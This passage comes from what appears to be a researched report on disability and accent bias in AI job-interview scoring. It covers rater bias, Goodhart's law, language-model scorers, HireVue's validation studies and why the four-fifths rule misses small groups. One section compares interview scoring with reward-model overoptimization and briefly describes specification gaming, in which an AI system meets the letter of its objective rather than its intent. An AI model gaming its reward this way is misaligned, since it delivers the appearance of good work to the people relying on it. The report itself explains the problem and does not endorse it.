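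*To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs of this in ratings of 260 people who had recorded mock interviews. Five raters had judged how strongly they would recommend hiring each person. Two other people labelled features that should have been irrelevant, including attractiveness, weight, accent and the state of the wall behind the speaker. A model that received only these labels predicted whether a rating was above average about as well as a neural network that analyzed the recordings (0.74 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1).

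This probably overstates the bias. Each person answered eight questions, and the same people appeared in both the training and test data. A combination of age, weight and wallpaper could therefore identify someone from the training data. Guessing "above average" every time would also have scored 0.68. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels might reflect qualities that matter for the job.

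They also tried to measure the effect of visible facial differences, but the two labellers recorded these in only 3% and 2% of answers, too few to draw a conclusion. Many disabilities are at least as rare, so a data set of this size is unlikely to reveal a bias against them.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Averaging three raters reduces this to about 0.35, but if all three take half a point off for a stutter, the average is still half a point too low. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar error that differs by group in the heights people report on dating websites. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so collecting more profiles would not give an accurate comparison.

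Training the raters could reduce the bias, and HireVue's emphasis on observable behaviour may have done so. But the practice sessions mainly taught raters to apply the scale the same way. If they all thought that a long pause showed poor composure, they could agree on a score and still misjudge someone who stutters.

### Corrupted inputs

A fair rating can still lead to an unfair score if the model receives the wrong information. Suppose a rater understands a deaf applicant's answer and gives it a 4, but the transcript is full of errors. The model has only the transcript, so it might predict a 2. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar mistake in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. If two monthly salaries arrived on 30 March and 29 April, the software could count both as one month's income and reduce the person's benefits, even though the amounts were correct.

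Accurate measurements can also produce wrong scores when what they measure has a different cause in disabled people. In the earlier example of speaking rate, confident applicants averaged 160 words a minute and hesitant ones 140. Suppose that raters give the confident applicants 4 points for confidence and the hesitant ones 3. A model that fits a straight line through these averages adds 0.05 points for each extra word per minute. It would therefore give a confident applicant with dysarthria, who speaks at 110 words a minute, a score of 1.5.

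This can happen even if no rater is biased (b = 0 in the equation). The model has learned the average confidence of people with a given speaking rate, and nearly all of those people have no speech impairment. A more flexible model might do better if it had enough examples of people with dysarthria, but with only one or two, its predictions would probably stay close to the line.

### Pressure on the measure

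A score that works well at first can become less accurate once people try to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms, all of which can occur in hiring:

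- **Regressional:** selecting people with high scores also selects people whose scores are too high by chance. A basketball team that chose players only by height would get tall players, but fewer good ones than it expected.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds for typical people breaks down for unusual ones, as with the applicant who speaks at 110 words a minute.
- **Causal:** changing the measure doesn't change the trait. Teaching applicants to smile more won't make them more interested in the job.
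- **Adversarial:** people with their own goals change their behaviour because they know about the measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial form with a story from colonial India, which they say may be a legend. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras. Job applicants who rehearse are acting much more reasonably, but they affect the measure in a similar way. In Hickman and colleagues' study, people who said more words got higher scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness. Applicants who knew this could raise both scores by talking for longer.

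Many of the students in the study spent considerable time on their interview answers or re-recorded them, some more than three times. Hickman and colleagues say it is unknown whether applicants can fake the scores, so it is also unclear how much rehearsal would help.

Rehearsal could disadvantage disabled applicants even if it didn't change their own scores. Suppose an employer interviews the top 20% of applicants, which at first means those who score above 70. An applicant with dysarthria scores 72 and gets an interview. Other applicants then learn to speak faster and gain five points each, which raises the cut-off to about 75. The applicant with dysarthria can't speak any faster, so the same answer still scores 72 and the employer now rejects them.

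Goodhart's law explains less about biased labels, because they cause harm even if nobody tries to raise their score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a closely related case, in which the person using a measure has ignored another factor that affects it. Their equation has the same form as the one for biased ratings. If the ignored factor resembles random error, selecting people by their scores works only slightly less well. A bias against stuttering differs from random error because it has a large effect on a few people and none on most.

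### Which faults are specification failures?

A wrong target is a specification failure, because the objective is not what the makers wanted. The health care software could have predicted costs perfectly and still sent help to the wrong patients. Likewise, a model could predict enthusiasm ratings perfectly and still give the employer little information about who would do the job well.

Biased labels also count as a specification failure, though this is more debatable. The ratings were the only information about communication skill in the model's training, so in practice they were the objective. In the example of repeated words, the model got better at predicting ratings by getting worse at measuring skill. One could still argue that the developer had the right objective, measuring communication skill, and collected bad data.

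Corrupted inputs usually cause a different kind of failure. If a rater gave the deaf applicant's answer a 4 and the model predicted a 2, the model did badly even on its training objective, and better transcripts would help without changing that objective. The failure is still partly one of specification, because developers usually train a model to minimise its *average* error. If one applicant in 1,000 gets a score that is two points too low, the average squared error rises by only 0.004. The employer may have wanted a system that works for every applicant, but minimising average error does little to correct such rare mistakes.

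Whether rehearsal causes a specification failure or a model error depends on whether it would also fool the human raters. If a rehearsed answer impresses both the raters and the model, the model still predicts ratings well, but the ratings have become a worse guide to the trait, which is a specification failure. If the answer raises the model's score but wouldn't impress a person, the model is making an error that its developers could correct with new training data.

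### Comparison with rewards in AI training

AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human feedback. People compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like a model that scores interviews, the reward model predicts human judgments and can learn the wrong reasons for them.

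*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model will then produce longer answers that are no better. The link between word count and personality scores could have the same effect if applicants learned to pad their answers.

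The comparison is weaker for efforts to raise the score. A developer can adjust a language model many thousands of times in response to its rewards, while a job applicant gets a few attempts and usually never sees a score. Interview scores are therefore likely to become unreliable more slowly, although a coaching company with many clients could speed this up.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that choosing the highest scores still works fairly well if the errors in a measure follow a bell curve, but that the highest scores can go with worse results if extreme errors are common enough. An interview rating on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be wrong by more than four points, so the second case is unlikely to apply to the ratings themselves.

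People are also better at deliberate strategy than the language models in the 2022 experiments, which were too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose. An applicant can read about an interview system and plan how to get a high score. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) explains that AI researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent. In hiring, applicants do the gaming, while the scoring model predicts ratings as its developers intended.

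The biggest difference from research on misspecified rewards is that a disabled applicant may get a low score for a good answer. That research mostly concerns systems that get a high reward for bad work, so developers can look for problems by examining the answers with the highest rewards. An employer that checks only the people it shortlisted will miss the disabled applicant's answer if the low score kept them off the shortlist.

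## Do language models that interview or score candidates avoid the problem?

In a newer approach, the developer gives a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, a transcript and a written description of a good answer, and asks it for a score. Unlike HireVue's models, this model isn't trained to predict raters' judgments, so the employer's past ratings can't bias it that way. But it has learned from the text it was trained on how people react to hesitant, ungrammatical or unusual speech, and those reactions can affect the score.

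### Scoring against written criteria

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for a simple system of this kind. The model receives a question, the applicant's answer, a category such as initiative, and a scale from 1 ("significant gap") to 5 ("far exceeds requirements"). It writes its reasons and a rating. The model then receives all the ratings and reasons in a second prompt and outputs a decision on whether the candidate should advance. An employer can change what counts as a good answer by editing a few sentences, without collecting thousands of rated interviews.

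Scores produced this way can agree well with people's. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) applied the method to the multiple mini interview, a series of short interviews that many medical schools use to choose students. One prompt prepared the transcript, and a separate prompt scored each criterion. With a leading model, the scores were as reliable as human experts' and better than those of smaller models trained for the task.

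The developers left out sound and video to avoid bias, but choosing prompts for their agreement with experts can bring it back, because the experts had watched the full videos. If a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with such experts, this favours prompts that reproduce the experts' reactions, including any reaction to a stutter that shows up in the transcript. The bias would probably be weaker than in a model trained on thousands of the experts' ratings, because choosing among ten prompts passes on far less information about those ratings.

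A scorer can only react to what it receives:

| Signal | Person watching a video | Language model reading a transcript | Model hearing the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still face or little eye contact | Yes | No | No |
| Flat or quiet voice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar pronunciation | Yes | Only through transcription errors | Yes |
| Repetitions and fillers | Yes | If the transcript keeps them | Yes |
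| Grammar of a dialect or second language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the experiments on language models concern the wording of an answer, which reaches every kind of scorer.

### Hedged answers and missing articles

Kharchenko and colleagues wrote a confident answer and a hedged answer to each of 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers. The hedged answers used phrases such as "I think" or "it seems". Seven language models scored simulated interviews of ten questions each, 20 times for each style.

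Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, which is about 20% lower. The paper describes the hedged scores as 25.6% lower, but that figure divides the gap by the hedged score instead of the confident one. Every model scored the confident answers higher, by between 0.41 and 1.30 points. A score of 3 means "meets requirements". All seven models gave hedged answers an average below 3, and six gave confident answers an average above it.

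Content may explain some of this gap, because the paired answers don't always contain the same information. When asked about juggling several projects, the hedged candidate says they try to prioritise by urgency and keep track of deadlines, while the confident one also mentions using task management tools. An interviewer who doesn't mind hedging might still prefer the second answer.

Candidates' style also affected ratings of their technical understanding. Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the largest gap, rated candidates as clearly understanding technical concepts in five of 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. Human raters can make the same mistake. In Whelpley and May's experiment, people who read transcripts rated autistic candidates as more attractive without seeing them.

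Telling the models not to penalise hedging reduced the gap by only about 10%. Adding worked examples and asking the models to explain their reasoning brought the total reduction to 22.5%. Further training that rewarded the models for scoring both versions alike worked better. So an employer who finds this kind of bias can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will remove it.

Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedging because women do it more than men in job interviews, but the difference they cite is small (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men). They didn't study hedging by disabled people. Their experiment is relevant to disability mainly because it shows that a model can mistake a manner of speaking for a lack of ability even without training on an employer's ratings.

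Researchers tested a written version of an accent by removing articles such as "the" and "a", which many speakers of Korean and Slavic languages leave out in English. Four of the seven models, including the largest, scored these answers significantly differently from the originals. Two showed no clear difference, and one was borderline. An applicant's first language can therefore affect a score even when the transcript records every word correctly.

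*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a known bias in language models toward longer answers, even when the extra words add nothing. When answers have a time limit, a model with this bias could give a speaker with dysarthria a lower score than a faster speaker who made the same points.

### Dialect

The best-known experiment on dialect used models that are now several generations old. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-4, short texts in African American Vernacular English or Standard American English. Some texts were direct translations of each other, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "am" in place of "be". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models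 what the writer was like and which job the writer might have.

Across 84 occupations, the models were slightly less likely to associate the African American texts with having any job, with an average score of −0.046, where zero would mean no difference. The difference was larger in which jobs they associated with the texts. The occupations least associated with the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, required a degree, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard.

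The same models gave much more positive answers when Hofmann and colleagues asked them directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about race but not how they judged the dialect, and larger models were no better. An employer who checks for bias by changing the name or stated race on an application could therefore miss a bias against the way an applicant speaks.

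Later models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All of them rated texts in African American Vernacular English lower on hireability, and the difference was significant for 14. The average gap was 0.31 points, compared with 0.77 for professional tone and 0.18 for intelligence. The gap for tone is easier to defend, since a rater might take "professional" to mean standard English, but that reasoning doesn't justify lower ratings for intelligence.

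Ranking applicants may make the problem worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared texts than when it judged them one at a time. An employer who wants a shortlist might ask for such a comparison.

These experiments mostly used short written texts. Rao and colleagues used interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom, according to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the two sets differently, even after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region. The researchers attributed the difference to the language of the answers. But the answers may also have differed in content between the countries, which is less of a concern when each text is paired with its translation.

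*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. When a model scored freelancers' profiles, demographic details had no significant effect on the average score, though the model did weigh some criteria differently by group, for instance penalising women less for charging high rates. But the profiles list skills, experience and prices and contain little of the person's own speech, so a model could score them fairly and still mark down a dialect.

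### Candidates described as disabled

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied what language models write when the prompt says that a candidate is disabled. They asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a conversation between two managers about hiring a teacher or software developer. Each prompt gave the candidate's age and experience, and all but a few said that the candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy. Some also gave the candidate's gender, nationality or caste.

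The researchers generated 2,820 conversations and looked for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting a disabled person's independence, assuming everyone with a disability is alike, or valuing a candidate only for adding diversity. People labelled 165 of them, and a language model labelled the rest after the team checked it against those labels. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% when the prompt gave no identity.

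Some of the remarks the models generated would be alarming in a real hiring discussion. One model generated a question about how a blind woman would manage a classroom. Others generated remarks based on the assumption that an autistic developer would have intense focus and a talent for spotting patterns. This sounds like praise but could lead an employer to expect abilities the person doesn't have. Four widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of the conversations, presumably because the wording was polite.

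Phutane and colleagues measured what the managers in the conversations said, not how often candidates got the job, so the 99.7% figure is not a rate of discrimination in hiring. Their categories of harm are also broad. One example is the remark that, with the right tools, disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", which some might find patronising and others might welcome. The baseline has only 60 conversations, and 26 of them were labelled as containing a harm even though nobody in them had a stated disability. Probably either some of the labels were wrong or the categories cover ordinary remarks about any candidate.

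The prompts also made disability prominent, whereas a model that scores a transcript usually isn't told about it. The result is more relevant to an applicant considering disclosing a disability so that the system will make allowances. Employers in the experiment described earlier gave better ratings when they knew that a candidate was autistic, but telling a language model may not have the same effect.

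### Models that hear the voice

A model that takes in audio directly doesn't depend on a separate transcript, but it can react to pitch, pauses and accent, which a transcript mostly removes.

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such models on five tasks. In one, the model acted as a senior HR manager, listened to a recording and assessed the speaker's competence, manner, cultural fit and suitable pay. In the others, it suggested hobbies, wrote a story, cast an actor or described a shopper. Different people read the same words, so any consistent difference between groups in the models' responses had to come from the speakers' voices.

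The bias score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how differently a model describes the groups. When there are two groups, a score of 2 could mean that the model recommends high pay for 50% of men and 48% of women. These were the average scores across the models:

| Task | Men and women | Accents, 406 speakers | Accents, 24 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
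| Writing a story | 12.1 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Describing a shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

Assessing candidates produced far less bias than the other tasks. With the larger set of speakers, accent had a significant effect for only one of the 12 models, and four had a score of exactly zero. With the smaller set, in which each person read 400 sentences, the effect was significant for seven models but still small.

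This is good news, but the design limits how much the result shows about job interviews. The speakers in the accent tests read set sentences or a set paragraph, so the recordings contained no interview answers to assess. A model that makes the same bland comments about everyone will get a bias score of zero. All the accent groups also spoke English as a second language, with first languages such as Arabic, Korean and Spanish, so a model that marked them all below native speakers by the same amount would also score zero.

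In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) studied how helpfully speech models respond to users. They used voice cloning to ask three models the same questions in six English accents, with a male and a female voice for each, and collected 2,880 replies. Another language model then rated the replies without being given the accent used in each question. Accent had no significant overall effect on rated helpfulness (p = 0.33).

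More sensitive methods did find a difference. When the judging model compared replies in pairs, replies to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192. Eighteen people who picked the best and worst reply from sets of four also found the replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than those to American voices. The replies were equally polite, but some gave vaguer advice.

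Two of the three models transcribed all six accents about equally well, so transcription errors probably don't explain the difference. But each accent had only one male and one female speaker, so something else about their voices could be the cause. On a five-point scale, the gap between the best- and worst-treated accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio but only 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, which gave the most helpful replies overall. Current models might do better.

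Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did not ask the models to score candidates, but an AI interviewer also has to reply to what it hears. If its follow-up questions are vaguer for some accents, those applicants will have less chance to give specific answers. Someone who later reads the transcript might blame the applicants for the lack of detail.

None of these audio experiments tested stuttered, dysarthric or deaf speech, and no published experiment appears to have measured how language models score job candidates who speak in these ways. This gap is large because these applicants are the most likely to be misunderstood.

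*Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026), the closest test, evaluated nine audio models on interviews with children who stutter. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from the recording, contradicted it, or did neither. The best model was right 68% of the time, and five were right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Several tended to answer that the statement followed whatever the recording contained, so stuttering can't account for all the errors. Still, a model that can't work out what a speaker said has no sound basis for scoring the answer.

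### A field experiment with AI interviewers

The strongest evidence in favour of AI interviewers comes from an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that varied who asked the questions but left the hiring decisions to human recruiters. Applicants in the Philippines were applying for entry-level customer service jobs with American and European companies. Of 67,056 eligible applications, the recruitment firm randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human interviewer. The other 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

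Applicants interviewed by the AI got an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) also reports that the improvement in retention lasted up to four months and that the two groups of employees were equally productive.

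Much of the gain in retention reflects the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be employed a month later. Even so, giving more people jobs without lowering productivity or retention is a good result. It also surprised the firm's recruiters, 48% of whom had predicted lower retention and only 13% higher retention.

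Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to consistency. Interviewers could cover up to 14 topics, and the AI covered enough of them, with a proper opening and closing, in 42% of interviews, compared with 39% for human interviewers. The AI also doesn't get tired or run late. This consistency could also help disabled applicants, particularly those who do better with clear questions in a predictable order.

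The experiment can't show whether it did, because the published description of the applicants covers their sex, age and work experience but not disability. The averages would also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose one applicant in 200 had a severe speech impairment and would normally get offers at the same rate as everyone else, but the AI interview prevented all of them from getting one. The overall offer rate would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with the measured improvement of 1.03 points.

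The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. People with unclear speech or hearing loss might be overrepresented in these groups, but nobody has reported whether they are. In *Better Together*, only 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed the AI interview, so its interview data also lacks most of the people an interview might have put off.

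The results are more informative about accent, because the agent successfully interviewed thousands of speakers of Philippine English. But Jabarian and Henkel note that this accent is close to a typical American one, and they didn't compare applicants with different accents. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also cautions that the experiment covered only one provider, labour market and type of job. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm, which had supplied the data but played no part in the analysis.

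When given a choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI. In a later survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, but the difference suggests that some applicants have good reason to prefer a machine. A person who expects an interviewer to react badly to a stutter might also prefer one, if it gives them time to finish speaking.

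### How applicants behave when an AI scores them

*Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study with a less favourable result. Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers who recorded interview answers. Those who knew an AI would evaluate them admitted to exaggerating more than those who expected a human, and an analysis of their videos supported this.

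The AI gave people who exaggerated their qualifications the same scores as people who honestly reported the same ones. Human evaluators seemed to notice the difference, and generally marked down the candidates who exaggerated and gave their highest ratings to those who seemed more authentic.

This is consistent with the field experiment. The voice agent in the Philippines told applicants at the start of the call that a person would evaluate the interview and make the decision. The Georgia applicants who exaggerated the most expected software to judge them. An employer could therefore use an AI to ask questions without creating the same incentive to exaggerate, as long as applicants know a person will assess their answers.

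The researchers also told one group that the AI would analyze their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. These applicants behaved as authentically as those who expected a human evaluator. Keeping the scoring secret seems to have encouraged the exaggeration in this experiment, although employers often do so for fear that applicants will manipulate their scores.

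The same explanation could help a disabled applicant. Someone with Parkinson's disease who learns that software will assess their facial expressions can ask for another format before the interview. Without it, they may never find out why they got a low score. Undetected exaggeration could also disadvantage applicants who answer literally and modestly, as some autistic people do, because their honest answers would compete with inflated ones. Melancon reports no results by disability, so both effects are guesses.

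### Comparison with human interviewers

Human interviewers share many of the same biases, so rejecting AI scoring would not give disabled applicants or people with accents a fair interview. In the experiments described earlier, people gave lower ratings to candidates with non-standard accents, to autistic candidates on video and to people who stutter. Hofmann and colleagues argue that models' bias against African American Vernacular English also comes from people, because models pick up stereotypes about its speakers from human writing.

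Nobody has directly compared human interviewers and language models on the same disabled candidates, so any comparison has to combine separate experiments. A model that reads only a transcript is probably fairer to someone with an expressionless face, a monotone voice or unusual eye contact, as long as their speech is clear, because the transcript leaves out the traits that people react to. For the same reason, it may also be fairer to someone with a strong accent and standard grammar.

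A human interviewer is probably better for someone with severely slurred speech or a deaf accent. People can ask the speaker to repeat a word and can get used to a voice, which may be why D.K.'s customers rated her well. An AI interviewer could also ask for repetition, or withhold a score when its confidence in what the applicant said is low. The experiments provide no evidence that current products do either reliably.

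A voice agent could be easier for people who stutter to talk to than many humans are, if it gives them time to finish and never looks bored or completes their sentences. But it would be worse than almost any human interviewer if it treated a block, in which the speaker is briefly unable to get a word out, as the end of an answer.

Interviewers have different biases, so an applicant whom one person dislikes may do well with the next. If many employers use the same model, an applicant could lose points for the same reason at each of them. But a successful correction to that model would help applicants at all of them, while changing the habits of thousands of interviewers is slow and expensive.

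Many employers will combine AI interviews with human judgment, which can combine the faults of both. In the field experiment, recruiters could read the transcript and listen to the recording of each AI interview. A recruiter with a low opinion of people who stutter could still have rejected an applicant for stuttering, even after the AI had asked every question and allowed time for every answer.

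## Why do validation studies and bias audits miss it?

Vendors and employers usually check a hiring test in two ways. In a validation study, they check whether scores agree with other evidence about the applicants. In a bias audit, they check whether some groups pass less often than others. Software that rejects nearly everyone with a particular disability can do well on both, because both rely on averages over large groups.

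### HireVue's own figures

Probably the best published validation of a commercial system is the one by Liff and colleagues, who tested the 15 HireVue models described earlier. These were their main results:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do scores agree with human ratings? | Answers that at least two people had rated | Average correlation of 0.66 |
| Do people get similar scores when they apply again? | About 182,000 pairs of answers, 44 days apart on average | Average correlation of 0.72 |
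| Do scores predict job performance? | 1,124 people in five organisations | Average correlation of 0.24 |
| Do average scores differ between groups? | Sex, race and age | Gaps of 0.14 standard deviations or less |

A correlation of 0.24 means the scores account for about 6% of the differences in performance between workers. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people. Even a correlation of 0.24 can be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but the scores can still be badly wrong about particular people.

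The performance measures varied. At a healthcare company's call centre, customers rated their satisfaction after a call or chat. At a manufacturer, supervisors gave each maintenance worker a single rating on a three-point scale after three months.

Liff and colleagues compared men with women, White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with one another, and people under 40 with people over 40. In four of the five organisations, they also compared scores by sex and race, and the largest gap was 0.20 standard deviations. They call the models "consistent and fair" across demographic backgrounds. The evidence supports this for the groups they tested, but they did not compare applicants with and without disabilities.

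Another of their results supports the earlier concern that a low communication rating can lower an applicant's other scores. Communication scores correlated more strongly with scores for the other competencies (0.74 on average) than with people's own ratings of communication.

*Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) also describes models trained to estimate intelligence from interviews. They predicted general mental ability, verbal ability and how intelligent a person seems to strangers, and did so better from what people said than from their voices or faces. The evidence of validity was mixed, and the researchers argue that developers should check more than whether a model agrees with the measure it was trained to predict. A system like this could give an applicant with aphasia a low intelligence estimate because they have difficulty finding words.

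### An outside audit

In October 2020 the psychologist Richard Landers finished auditing HireVue's assessments, and HireVue (2020) published a summary. Landers spent 18 hours on meetings and reading, collected 983 pages of documents from HireVue, and took the video interview and game-based tests as an applicant would. HireVue suggested factual corrections to a draft. Landers reviewed the company's evidence but did not test the software on a new group of applicants.

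Landers praised how HireVue works out which skills a job needs and how it trains its raters, and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach.

Agreement between the raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, depending on the competency, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Landers compared this with a typical figure of 0.84 in earlier research on structured interviews, but noted that the two might not be comparable. HireVue's raters may have judged single answers, while much of the earlier research used ratings of whole interviews.

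Pass rates were similar across race, sex and age groups. Landers called this unsurprising because HireVue adjusts its models to remove such differences. Landers recommended that each employer also check its own applicants.

Landers reported that HireVue provides accommodations to disabled applicants on request and recommends another form of assessment when it can't make the interview equitable. Landers wrote that, in this way, "HireVue avoids making claims" about whether its scores are valid for disabled people. This is a reasonable position for applicants who ask for an accommodation, but the software also scores disabled people who don't ask, and nobody had checked whether those scores were valid.

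### A worked example

Suppose that software scores applicants partly on competence, which the employer wants, and partly on fluency, which the job doesn't need:

$$\text{Score} = 0.6 \times \text{competence} + 0.4 \times \text{fluency}$$

Among most applicants, competence and fluency are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.72, and a correlation of 0.832 with competence. A real hiring test would almost never have a correlation this high.

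Suppose a speech condition lowers fluency by 1.5 but doesn't affect competence. Everyone with the condition loses 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points, or 0.83 standard deviations of the score. If the employer sets a cut-off that 30% of other applicants pass, about 9% of people with the condition will pass. Someone with the condition has to be one standard deviation more competent than another applicant to get the same score.

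If 2% of applicants have the condition, the score's correlation with competence across all applicants falls from 0.832 to about 0.826. A validation study would need an enormous sample to detect so small a change.

A separate study of people with the condition would also miss the problem if the researchers looked only at the correlation. Everyone in this group loses the same 0.6 points, which lowers their scores but doesn't change the differences between them, so the correlation is again 0.832.

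Comparing pass rates should detect the problem better. Under the **four-fifths rule**, the usual US standard, a group's pass rate is a sign of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. People with the condition pass at 29% of the rate of others, far below that threshold.

However, an employer that checked disability at all would probably put all disabled applicants in one group. Suppose that people with this condition make up a fifth of disabled applicants, and the software treats the rest like everyone else:

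| Group | Pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a disability | 30% | 1.00 |
| Applicants with the speech condition | 9% | 0.29 |
| All disabled applicants | 26% | 0.86 |
| All disabled applicants, if nobody with the condition passed | 24% | 0.80 |

The ratio of 0.86 meets the four-fifths rule. Even if the software rejected every person with the condition, the ratio would be exactly 0.80, which still passes. The Aon case study described earlier has the same weakness.

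An employer that interviews only the top few applicants could also exclude far more people with the condition than a test at a lenient cut-off would show. The pass rates that Landers reviewed are based on an assumed cut-off at the 34th percentile, which about two thirds of applicants pass. If 66% of other applicants passed, the ratio for people with the condition would be 0.51 instead of 0.29.

The size of the penalty in this example is invented, and a real condition would affect some people more than others. But the dilution would occur with any penalty that falls on a small part of a larger group.

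The four-fifths rule may be losing its official status. It comes from 1978 federal guidelines that the EEOC plans to rescind. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to take final action in November, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

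### Agreement with people who share the bias

In the worked example, the researchers could see each applicant's true competence. Real validation studies mostly compare scores with human ratings. A model that has learned the raters' bias agrees with those ratings better than a fair model would, so the bias raises its convergent validity.

*HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a piece of HireVue's own marketing, describes a model under which women passed at 0.76 times the rate of men. After HireVue adjusted it, the ratio rose to 0.93, while the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Anyone who chose between the two versions by convergent validity alone would have picked the one that failed the four-fifths rule. The loss of accuracy was small, which suggests that it might also be small for similar corrections for disability, but a developer can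 make those corrections only after finding the gap.

A high retest correlation doesn't rule out bias. If a person stutters in both interviews and loses the same number of points each time, the two scores will agree closely.

Another vendor tried to deal with biased ratings by having people from several ethnic backgrounds judge videos of 810 job seekers on qualities such as confidence and engagement (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020, *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*). It removed raters who disagreed too much with the others and averaged the scores of at least five people for each video. Its models used facial movements and voice.

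This is a sensible way to reduce biases that differ between raters, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. Few of the videos would show anyone who stutters, so a rater who didn't mark down stuttering would probably stay on the panel, but the other raters' scores would outweigh that rater's each time.

Singhania and colleagues also defined confidence as whether the average viewer would agree that a candidate projects it. They did this partly to answer critics who say that software can't read people's inner states from their faces. Under this definition, a low score for someone with Parkinson's disease counts as correct if the average viewer would misjudge them as lacking confidence. The definition protects the developer from being accused of inaccuracy, but an employer who sees "confidence" on a report is likely to take it as a fact about the applicant.

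Checking scores against later outcomes is better if those outcomes don't depend on interviewers' impressions, but they often do. Singhania and colleagues tested whether their scores predicted interview results at three companies, but those results depended on what other interviewers thought. Leutner and colleagues list six studies of HireVue's custom models, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.49. The highest comes from by far the largest study, which covered 53,194 flight attendant applicants and used who got hired as the outcome.

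That study may also explain a puzzling figure in the audit. HireVue told Landers that its scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes across 20 studies and 83,569 people, about twice the figure that Liff and colleagues later published. Landers complained that the company hadn't described the outcomes in enough detail. If the flight attendant study was one of the 20, flight attendants made up nearly two thirds of the people, and the average mostly reflects how well the software predicted hiring decisions.

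In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues call a measure biased if people with the same true level of a trait get systematically different scores depending on their group. A difference in average scores isn't enough to show bias, since a tape measure isn't biased for showing that men are taller than women, and equal averages don't show that a measure is fair. To test for bias, researchers need some other way to find out the true level, and they don't have one if their only evidence is the ratings of people who dislike stuttering.

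### Too few people, and most of them unknown

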